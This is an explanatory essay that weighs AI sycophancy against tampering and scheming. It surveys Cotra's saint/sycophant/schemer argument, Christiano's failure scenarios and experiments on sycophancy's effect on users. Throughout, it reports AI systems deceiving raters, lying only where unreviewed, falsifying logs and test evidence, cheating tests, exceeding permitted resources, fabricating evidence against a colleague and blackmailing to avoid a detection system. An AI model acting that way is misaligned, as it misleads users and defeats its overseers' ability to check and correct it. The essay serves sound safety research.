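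The effect of feedback depends on who gives it and what they know. If raters see an incomplete log, more ratings of it will only teach the agent to hide its errors more reliably. Raters who already know the truth and prefer to hear it can correct sycophancy without any new information.

Manipulation would rank close to tampering on most of these criteria, but its effects can be harder to undo.

### Why damage to other checks matters most

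Suppose a company's software develops 20 faults a year, and each wastes ten hours of work a week until someone fixes it. If engineers read an accurate log and fix each fault after two weeks, the company loses 400 hours. If an agent has falsified the log and each fault goes unnoticed for 26 weeks, the company loses 5,200 hours. The company loses the extra 4,800 hours because of the tampering, even though the agent caused none of the faults.

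Tampering ranks above a sycophantic or deceptive answer, when the stakes are otherwise similar, mainly because it can remove a check on other faults. People limit the harm from most faults by finding and fixing them, so losing a check does more harm the more faults it would have caught, and those can include sycophancy and deception. Scheming undermines tests in a similar way. If a model behaves well only because it is being tested, a good result is no longer evidence that the model is safe in other respects.

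The ranking has exceptions. A falsified log does little harm if engineers also have an independent record. Sycophancy can weaken a check when the model flatters the people doing the checking, as may have happened when trial users approved OpenAI's GPT-4o update. An engineer who asks an assistant whether a safety test is adequate may also end up with a worse test if the assistant approves it instead of criticizing it.

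### A child who has to hire an adult

Ajeya Cotra's analogy of saints, sycophants and schemers is about a case where people have no reliable check to begin with. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child has no CVs or references to go on, only interviews and trial periods.

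Some applicants are Saints, who want to help the child. Sycophants want to please the child in the short term or follow the child's instructions literally. Schemers want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes. The child could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but would not know which plan was best. If the child chose the applicant whose decisions were closest to the child's own, the company would probably fail, because it would be run on an eight-year-old's judgement. The child could also let each applicant run the company for a trial period and keep whoever produced the best results. But a Sycophant could make the results look good, and a Schemer could work honestly until the trial ended.

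In the analogy, the child stands for the people who train a powerful model, and the hiring process for training. The argument needs several premises:

- The model is much more capable than the people judging it, so it can pass any test they are able to design.
- Those people judge it by its behaviour and cannot see why it behaves that way.
- More than one motive can produce the behaviour they want, and training may not find the motive they had in mind. Cotra compares this to an image classifier that learns to recognise objects by colour when its developers expected it to use shape.
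- The model has goals in a sense strong enough for the difference in motive to matter.
- People give it real control, and discover their mistake too late to take that control back.

Cotra reports that optimists reject several of these. They expect models to work more like tools, without long-term goals, or think that a model rewarded for honesty when people can check its answers will probably also be honest when they can't. They also expect developers to practise on milder versions of the problem and to refuse to deploy a model that might be dangerous. Cotra calls her view fairly unstable but gives significant weight to the pessimistic answers.

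The premise about control fits current systems least well. The child appoints someone only once, while developers can test a model repeatedly and withdraw it after release, as OpenAI did within days of the GPT-4o update. The premise about capability already holds for some work, such as long programs that raters don't have time to check.

### Why a capable Sycophant could be disastrous

Cotra defines Sycophants by their motive, so they can do much more than agree with people. One of her examples is a financial adviser that earns approval when its customers make money, and learns to put them into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. A biotechnology model that earns approval for developing cures quickly could secretly release pathogens it already understands. She adds that Sycophants may edit cameras and sensors so that outcomes always look good. Evidence that agreeable answers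 do little harm would therefore not show that a very capable approval-seeker is safe.

People would sometimes discover such acts and give them low ratings. Cotra is unsure whether this would turn a Sycophant into a Saint or teach it to hide the acts better. If the model hid them well enough, people might be unable to tell which had happened.

Schemers remain worse in one respect, because they need people's approval only while people control them. Cotra argues that a Schemer might use violence once it could win a conflict. A Sycophant needs people to keep approving, so it has a reason to avoid harm that they will notice. Developers could also reward a Sycophant for exposing other models. Pessimists reply that this would fail if most models were Schemers, which would not care about the reward and might do better by cooperating with each other.

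### Catastrophe without deliberate deceit

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a disaster that requires no deliberate deceit. Machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises his argument that measurable goals are already easier to pursue than others, and that machine learning widens the difference. Society then pursues the measurable goals far beyond the point where they still match what people want.

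For example, a company could raise its customer-satisfaction score every year while its customers became worse off in ways the survey did not measure. This could happen without any single decision doing much harm or any system intending to mislead anyone. By the criteria above, the danger comes from people failing to notice the problem and losing the ability to reverse it.

In the second part of Christiano's account, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which can lead to a sudden breakdown. These systems are closer to Cotra's Schemers. In the discussion below the post, Christiano says he thinks developers could probably prevent AI systems from killing people by having them choose actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. In the first scenario, those videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because the problem would involve facts too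 complicated for people to understand. He would worry about AI killing everyone only if training had produced systems with aims of their own.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, objected that a system rewarded for good-looking videos might corrupt the camera, a danger Christiano had described himself. Christiano replied that most ways of doing this involve intermediate steps with signs of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He expected this defence to fail, but only at a late stage.

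Shulman also doubted that the slow catastrophe could last. If people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to repair the damage, and if they had lost the power to repair it, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano conceded that this period might be short, but defended his focus on it because it contains the last chances to prevent the disaster. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the first scenario is likely enough to worry about, though its author considers none of the objections decisive.

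### How sycophancy affects people's judgement

Those arguments concern systems more powerful than today's. To find out whether ordinary sycophancy is harmless, researchers need to measure its effects on people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did so in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. (Myra Cheng also led the earlier research on social sycophancy that introduced ELEPHANT.)

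In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute that a Reddit community had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict in a live chat with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how much the approving replies changed average answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the disapproving replies.

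| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, labelled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants who had read approving replies also apologised or admitted fault in fewer of their messages to the other person, 50% compared with 75% for those who had read disapproving replies. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to these either, although people trusted it less.

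Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the approving model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Some called it objective or fair. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found such remarks in 7% of the comments on the approving model and 8% of those on the disapproving one. These results suggest that people did not easily notice the bias and that they would reward it in their ratings.

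However, the researchers instructed the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the results measure the difference between approval and condemnation. The effect of a fair-minded reply could fall anywhere between the two. The results also don't show that people would prefer a sycophantic model to one that weighed both sides kindly. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

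The live-chat experiment is the most realistic, but its conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so nobody knows whether participants were wrong to feel more certain. All three experiments asked people what they intended to do immediately after one exchange. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up to see whether participants apologised or their relationships suffered. For the average user, the experiments show a change in judgement that could lead to harm. The effect on willingness to make amends was about half a point in the live chat. Repeated use might increase the effect, or people might learn to discount the praise.

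### What "49% more often" means

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with human advisers and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. If this is a relative increase, the models would affirm about 58 actions out of 100 when people affirmed 39, but the difference in the underlying figures is much larger.

| Prompts | Human rate | Average model rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 open-ended requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
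| 2,000 Reddit posts judged to show the writer at fault | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or problematic actions | No comparison | 47% |

On the requests for advice, the models affirmed an action about 2.2 times as often as people did, a difference of 48 percentage points. A relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the researchers selected only posts where the human verdict went against the writer. The 49% figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it appears to be in percentage points. Only the 48-point difference compares the models with human replies that were not selected by verdict.

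The rates for advice cover only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues excluded implicit and neutral replies because human labellers could not reliably tell the two apart. This removed 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. According to the counts in the 2025 version, the models explicitly affirmed the user in about 25% of all their replies, and people did so in 12%. Counting all replies narrows the difference to 13 percentage points, although the models still affirmed users about twice as often. Two of the 11 models explicitly affirmed users no more often than people did.

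The researchers tested models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between March and August 2025, so the rates do not describe the assistants that most people use now.

### Delusions and deaths

A failure can severely harm a few people even when its average effect is small. A chatbot may agree at any hour with someone who has begun to believe that they are receiving secret messages, long after friends have started to object. The person could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation and find the belief harder to give up. Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that a model can learn to encourage the few people who reward it for doing so while treating everyone else well.

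Cheng and colleagues write that high-profile incidents have linked sycophancy to delusions, self-harm and suicide. They cite a *New York Times* article from June 2025 about people who spiralled after talking to chatbots, and a CNN report from August 2025 on a family's lawsuit against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over a teenager's suicide. These sources show that people have reported such harm, but they don't establish that sycophancy caused a death. A lawsuit sets out one side's allegations, and a settlement would not necessarily decide whether they were true.

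Even a detailed record of someone's conversations can leave the cause uncertain. People who are becoming ill may use a chatbot more, so heavy use could be a result of their illness as well as a reason it gets worse. A chatbot could also contribute to a death without being sycophantic, for example by giving dangerous information or failing to direct the person to help. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* notes that people often cite "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions associated with chatbot use, to show how easily AI can influence someone. It calls for more substantial research into dependence and the long-term influence of AI companions.

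The experiments by Cheng and colleagues cannot settle the question, because they chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants. Researchers could not ethically assign people with delusions to a sycophantic chatbot, but if a developer shared its data, they could compare signs of crisis among existing users before and after an update that made a model more or less agreeable.

### How a frequent small harm can outweigh a rare large one

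An invented calculation shows how the ranking can change. Suppose that people make a billion requests for personal advice in a year and that assistants give undeserved approval in 10% of their replies. One in a hundred of those replies costs someone a day, perhaps because a quarrel goes on longer. The expected loss is:

1,000,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 day = 1,000,000 days

Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an AI system falsifies the monitoring of some major service and so conceals a serious fault. If this would cost a million people 100 days each, the expected loss is:

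0.001 × 1,000,000 × 100 days = 100,000 days

With these numbers, sycophancy does ten times as much expected harm as tampering. Tampering does more if the chance of an incident is above 1 in 100.

| Invented assumptions | Expected loss from sycophancy | Expected loss from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000,000 days | 100,000 days |
| Chance of a tampering incident is 1 in 50 | 1,000,000 days | 2,000,000 days |
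| Only 1 in 10,000 undeserved approvals costs a day | 10,000 days | 100,000 days |
| Chance of an incident is 1 in 50, and 1 in 10 undeserved approvals costs a day | 10,000,000 days | 2,000,000 days |

None of these inputs is known. Developers could estimate how many people ask for advice, and researchers could measure how often the replies give undeserved approval. To learn how often that approval does harm, researchers would have to track what people did over the following weeks or months. The chance of a major tampering incident is much harder to estimate, because a few years without one are compatible with a chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000. The two losses are also linked. If an AI system falsified the records that developers use to detect sycophancy, undeserved approval would continue for longer and the first total would rise.

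Expected losses also count a day lost by each of a million people the same as a million days lost by a few. Someone who gives extra weight to deaths or irreversible harm would rank the failures differently, even if they agreed on every number.

Estimates of the largest harms rest on personal judgement. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds, and he put the loss from a complete failure at close to 100%. If his guess is right, the expected loss exceeds every loss in the table. But the guess covers all alignment failures together, so it does not show how much of the danger comes from systems that seek approval and how much from systems that scheme.

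## Whether sycophantic models tend to become deceptive

Sycophancy would be more serious if it led to deception. A sycophantic model might become deceptive because it has learned to pursue approval by any means that work, so it agrees with people who want agreement and hides its failures from people who would disapprove of them. Or training might teach it only to agree, and the habit might then spread to other kinds of dishonesty. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument is about models that pursue approval in general, while the experiments mostly test whether one kind of misbehaviour leads to others.

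### Cotra's argument

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do the computer work of scientists and engineers. People judge Alex's work, sometimes using automatic measures such as a game score, and reward it accordingly. Cotra assumes that this method can produce a model able to do frontier research by itself, and that Magma keeps making Alex more powerful while taking only the most obvious safety measures. She doesn't claim that all of this will happen, but she thinks that if it did, AI systems would more likely than not take control from people.

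Cotra's argument begins with cases in which honesty earns less reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by lying about or softening a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra expects modern evaluators to have similar blind spots. Alex could also earn more reward by seeming kinder or more hard-working than it is, or by making a supply chain more efficient day to day but less resilient to rare shortages. She lists telling people what they want to hear and misleading them about the quality of the work among the ways to earn reward in training.

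Cotra then argues that a capable model would learn to recognize these cases. She calls this skill situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about oneself and one's circumstances. A dog shows some of it when it steals food only while nobody is looking. Cotra expects Alex to resemble an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. It would learn about its evaluators from their feedback, everything it had read, and its work training other models.

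Once Alex has this knowledge, a policy of aiming for a high score, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", does better than an honest one. It scores as well as honesty wherever honesty scores best, and higher everywhere else. The two policies tie overall only if training contains no case in which Alex could see that dishonesty would score higher.

An invented example shows what happens when people start correcting the model. Suppose Alex answers 1,000 questions and earns a point for every answer its raters accept. On 100 of them, the raters hold a false belief and accept only the answer that matches it. Magma then has experts review Alex's answers to 60 of these. The experts give one point for each honest answer and deduct five for each false one.

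| Policy | Points without review | Points with review |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly every time | 900 | 960 |
| Give the false answer on all 100 questions | 1,000 | 640 |
| Give it only on the 40 that experts don't review | 940 | 1,000 |

With the review, indiscriminate lying becomes the worst policy, and the best dishonest policy beats honesty by 40 points instead of 100. But lying only where nobody checks still scores highest, if Alex can tell where nobody will check.

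Cotra expects the same thing to happen with more serious misbehaviour. If Magma caught Alex bypassing its security and gave it a large negative reward, Alex would learn to avoid acts that people could discover and punish later. It would become more patient, and researchers would see fewer warning signs.

She worries that a policy of manipulating evaluators during training would favour far worse acts once Alex worked in the outside world and people could no longer follow what it was doing. She does not think the manipulation during training would be a catastrophe in itself, since students, employees and advertisers do similar things all the time. In this account, a sycophantic model can become deceptive without acquiring a new aim if it meets a situation in which deception is rewarded more than agreement.

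### The version by Ngo and colleagues

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a similar argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, but they distinguish a model's behaviour in training from the goals it may carry beyond training. They use the term "situationally-aware reward hacking" for when a model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in its feedback only when it predicts that nobody will notice. Their examples of this behaviour include both sycophancy, where a model matches its supervisor's stated views regardless of the truth, and careful deception, where a model tells only the lies that existing tools for inspecting neural networks cannot expose.

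A model could learn to deceive its raters without any aim beyond the next reward. To have a reason to scheme, it would also need goals that extend beyond training. Ngo and colleagues expect models to develop such goals, but they argue for this separately. Someone could therefore accept that sycophantic models will learn to deceive their raters without accepting that they will learn to scheme.

Ngo and colleagues, like Cotra, expect that punishing misbehaviour will reinforce subtler forms of it. In one precedent, simulated organisms evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them, stopping the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resuming it afterwards. The organisms had nothing resembling an understanding of the test, so selection can produce this pattern even in very simple systems.

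Their March 2025 revision added evidence that had appeared since 2022, including the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues and the case of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke into its own test environment to get hidden information it needed for a task. That is a clear case of gaming a task, but o1 was not trying to please anybody.

### Goals or habits

Cotra's argument assumes that training favours a model that works out what will score well. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that reward strengthens whatever the model was doing when the reward arrived, and doesn't usually give the model the goal of getting reward.

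Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when it is rewarded, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any tendency to seek it. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their main goal.

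The objection works best for a learner that starts out knowing nothing about reward. Turner says he had not analysed models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra points out that such a model may already understand reward well because it has read many papers about it. It could therefore reason early on about what its raters want, and training could strengthen that reasoning. The type of training may also matter. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagrees with Turner and considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

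Cotra's argument also doesn't require a model to value reward for its own sake. A model that wanted to discover the secrets of the universe might seek high scores because developers are more likely to build similar models if it scores well. During training, it would behave just like a model that cared only about the score.

The two views make different predictions about a model rewarded during training only for agreement. If it has acquired a habit of endorsing what users say, there is no special reason to expect it to hide a failed test from a user who hasn't expressed an opinion. If it has learned to work out what pleases people, it may hide the failure at the first opportunity. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues tested this, because they rewarded their models for misleading people on the same kinds of task they later used to measure deception.

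### How rare behaviour becomes common

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model does. Turner argues that a sensible agent won't try every action to see how rewarding it is, just as most people never try cocaine. Training could therefore reinforce sycophancy without reinforcing deception, because a model often agrees with users even before preference training but may almost never tell elaborate lies about its work.

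Under the formula for the ideal trained model, a behavior's rate after training depends heavily on its rate before training. At β = 5, scoring one point more than the alternatives multiplies a response's odds by 148. If the starting model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its responses, and agreement scores one point more than correction, the trained model agrees in 98%. If the starting model tells a particular lie in one response out of a million, the same advantage raises the rate to only about 0.015%. In practice, training might miss the lie, because a sample of 100,000 responses would have only about a one in ten chance of containing it.

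Repeated training weakens this protection. If developers train a model in several rounds, each starting from the result of the last, the ideal rate of the lie rises from 0.015% after one round to about 2% after two and 77% after three. A model could also arrive at a lie in smaller steps. A model that softens bad news will sometimes leave it out, and one that leaves it out will sometimes deny it, so training can strengthen each step once the previous one has become common. This is the most direct way sycophancy could lead to deception without a change in the model's goals.

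Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested how easily training can bring out misbehaviour that testers had not seen before. He built tasks that a model could complete within stated rules but that gave a higher reward if it broke them. In one, the model completed computing jobs using an outside service and could exceed its permitted usage. In another, it repaired software and published test evidence, and could publish an old report as if it applied to the current version. A program calculated the reward from the measured results, regardless of whether the model had followed the rules.

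Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on these tasks. The model broke the rules more often after training, including on nine versions of the computing task where it had not broken them in any of 36 attempts before training. This doesn't prove that training created the behaviour. A model that broke the rules 5% of the time would still have a 16% chance of not breaking them in 36 attempts, and Shen selected these nine versions because the model had not broken the rules on them. But a developer who relied on the earlier test would have wrongly predicted the model's behaviour after training.

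### What penalties teach

In the example with 1,000 questions, dishonesty raised Alex's score because Alex knew which answers the experts would review. If they reviewed 60% of the contested questions at random, an honest answer to a contested question would earn 0.6 points on average and a false one would lose 2.6. Alex would then score highest by always answering honestly. If they reviewed only 10% at random, false answers would again score higher than honest ones, unless the experts raised the penalty from five points to more than eight.

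Developers can create this uncertainty by staging opportunities to cheat and punishing a model that takes them. Cotra accepts that this would stop Alex from misbehaving in some cases where it would not have been caught. But as Alex learned more, it would find opportunities that people could not have staged. For example, if it found a flaw in Magma's software using knowledge about hardware that no human had, it could be fairly sure the flaw was not a trap. Using better-informed judges has a similar limit, because Alex could learn what even the best of them get wrong.

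Shen's experiments give some support to the view that penalties teach good behaviour. He trained other versions of the model with a one-point penalty whenever the record of a run showed a broken rule. In theory, following the rules is the best policy if the penalty exceeds the most a model can gain by breaking them. On 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence changed along the way, the model trained with a penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the task reward alone. Both models completed all the real work. The penalty was less effective on a model that had already learned to break rules, removing only some of the violations.

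However, the program that ran these tasks recorded every violation, and the model could not alter the record. The model therefore received the same penalty for a hidden violation as for an open one, so the experiment could not show whether penalties teach concealment. In Li and colleagues' role-playing task, the penalty depended on a fallible monitor, and the agent did learn to evade it.

Another reply to Cotra is that a model may learn honesty early and keep it. Parents teach children not to steal at an age when they are easy to catch, and most of those children grow into adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. A weak model that gets caught whenever it tries to deceive might likewise develop a lasting aversion to deception. Cotra doubts that such an aversion would survive if training kept rewarding deception. She would take the objection more seriously if researchers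 could repeatedly predict how training falls short of maximising reward. For example, they might correctly predict that a model able to recognise red, and rewarded for approaching red objects, would approach purple ones instead.

In 2022, Cotra thought she could not learn much from simple experiments because models at the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. That reason is weaker now, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 expected a scorer to read their records and looked for ways to falsify them.

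### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

To test whether misbehaviour spreads, researchers train a model to misbehave in one narrow way and then test it in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable way to prevent this was inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated, but they did not become misaligned more broadly.

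Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail, and its instructions included hints about how to cheat. They then tested the trained models in several unrelated settings. In one, a model working for a trading firm could gain influence by inventing evidence that a human colleague had broken the law. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour.

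Misalignment increased at about the same point in training as cheating did, and it did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, the models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested, so its effect may depend on the model or the prompt's wording.

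These results are evidence that cheating can spread to deception, since fabricating evidence against a colleague is deceptive by any usual definition. But they don't fit Cotra's explanation very well. Models pursued the score by cheating both with and without the inoculation prompt, but only those without it became broadly misaligned, so pursuing the score was not enough to cause the spread. The spread seems to have depended on the association between cheating and bad behaviour in general, which the prompt weakened by presenting cheating as permitted.

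Jose and Stastny also tried to remove this association before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but this was a poor guide to the effect of further training. After it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents.

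If the association explains the spread, sycophancy may spread less readily than cheating. People treat cheating on a test as a clear violation but often excuse flattery as politeness, and a model that learned from their writing may have picked up the same distinction. Neither MacDiarmid and colleagues nor Jose and Stastny tested this, because they started from cheating. Researchers have found that models trained on easily gamed tasks can progress from sycophancy to more serious gaming, although the most serious kind remained very rare. This shows that a progression is possible, but it is weak evidence that sycophantic models usually become deceptive.

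### Shared or separate mechanisms

If a single internal mechanism produced both sycophancy and deception, training that strengthened one would probably strengthen the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise are separate, which makes a single drive to please people less likely, at least in the models they studied. But they didn't investigate how either relates to deception.

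Misbehaviour that spreads widely may have a common source. Jose and Stastny report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found that internal features associated with misaligned personas control whether narrow training leads to broad misalignment. A model that learned to cheat could then deceive people because it had come to act like a generally dishonest character. Sycophancy might lead to deception in the same way if it also activated these features.

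Researchers could test whether sycophancy and deception share a mechanism by strengthening a model's internal direction for false agreement and then asking the model to report on a task it had failed. If it started hiding the failure, the two behaviours would have at least part of their mechanism in common. If it didn't, training could still produce both, because raters can reward flattery in one conversation and a false report in another. Separate mechanisms would be evidence against one habit spreading into the other, but not against Cotra's claim that training favours whatever earns approval.

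### What Anthropic reports about its current models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model, released on 22 September, had the best results of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It was also much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had extended its tests to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

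This trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show that sycophancy and deception decline together. A good overall result combines many behaviours, which can change in different directions. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. A model can therefore become better at staying within its limits and worse at refusing harmful instructions. To find out whether a more sycophantic model is also more deceptive, developers would need to report the two separately and use the same tests on successive versions.

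Anthropic's assessment of the overall risk has not improved with the test results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still low for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports the same rating for the next version of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic announced that version on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

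These ratings concern catastrophes, so they are weak evidence of how often a model misleads users. But they illustrate a problem that Cotra described in 2022. Researchers will find less misbehaviour over time if safety training works, but also if models learn to recognise and pass the tests. Better audit results therefore can't settle which explanation is right. It is more useful to look at evidence the model did not expect people to examine, such as records of what it did when a test went wrong.

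### Human approval and automatic tests

A model may be both sycophantic and deceptive without one causing the other, because developers train models on several kinds of reward. Shen's experiments show that misleading reports can arise even when training involves no human approval. In the software-repair task, training raised the reported score nearly to its maximum while the model did less actual repair than before. In the computing task, the model earned its higher reward by doing more real work, but it did some of that work with resources it had no permission to use.

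The model also learned to break the rules in an experiment where only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking them more than keeping them. After 128 rounds of updates, it earned a higher reward by breaking the rules in 97.9% of its attempts at the computing task. This shows that occasional flaws in automatic rewards can be enough to teach a model to break rules. But Shen designed the tasks so that rules and rewards would conflict, and studied only one small model, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in a developer's own training.

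Human approval is a more natural explanation for sycophancy than automatic tests are. A human rater may have opinions the model can agree with and feelings it can avoid hurting, which an automatic check on a sum does not. Automatic tests may still contribute indirectly. In OLMo 3, the training stage that used them raised one measure of sycophancy more than any other stage did, though the reason is unclear.

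The explanation for a model's deception depends on whom it misleads and about what. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, users' ratings rewarded false booking confirmations, so human approval is the better explanation. When a programming agent submits outdated evidence or writes code to fool a checker, automatic tests are the better explanation, because the reward depends on the checker rather than on pleasing anyone. An assistant that flatters its users and also misreports its test results may have learned to flatter from people's ratings and to misreport from automatic tests. In that case, making it less sycophantic would do little to make its reports more accurate.
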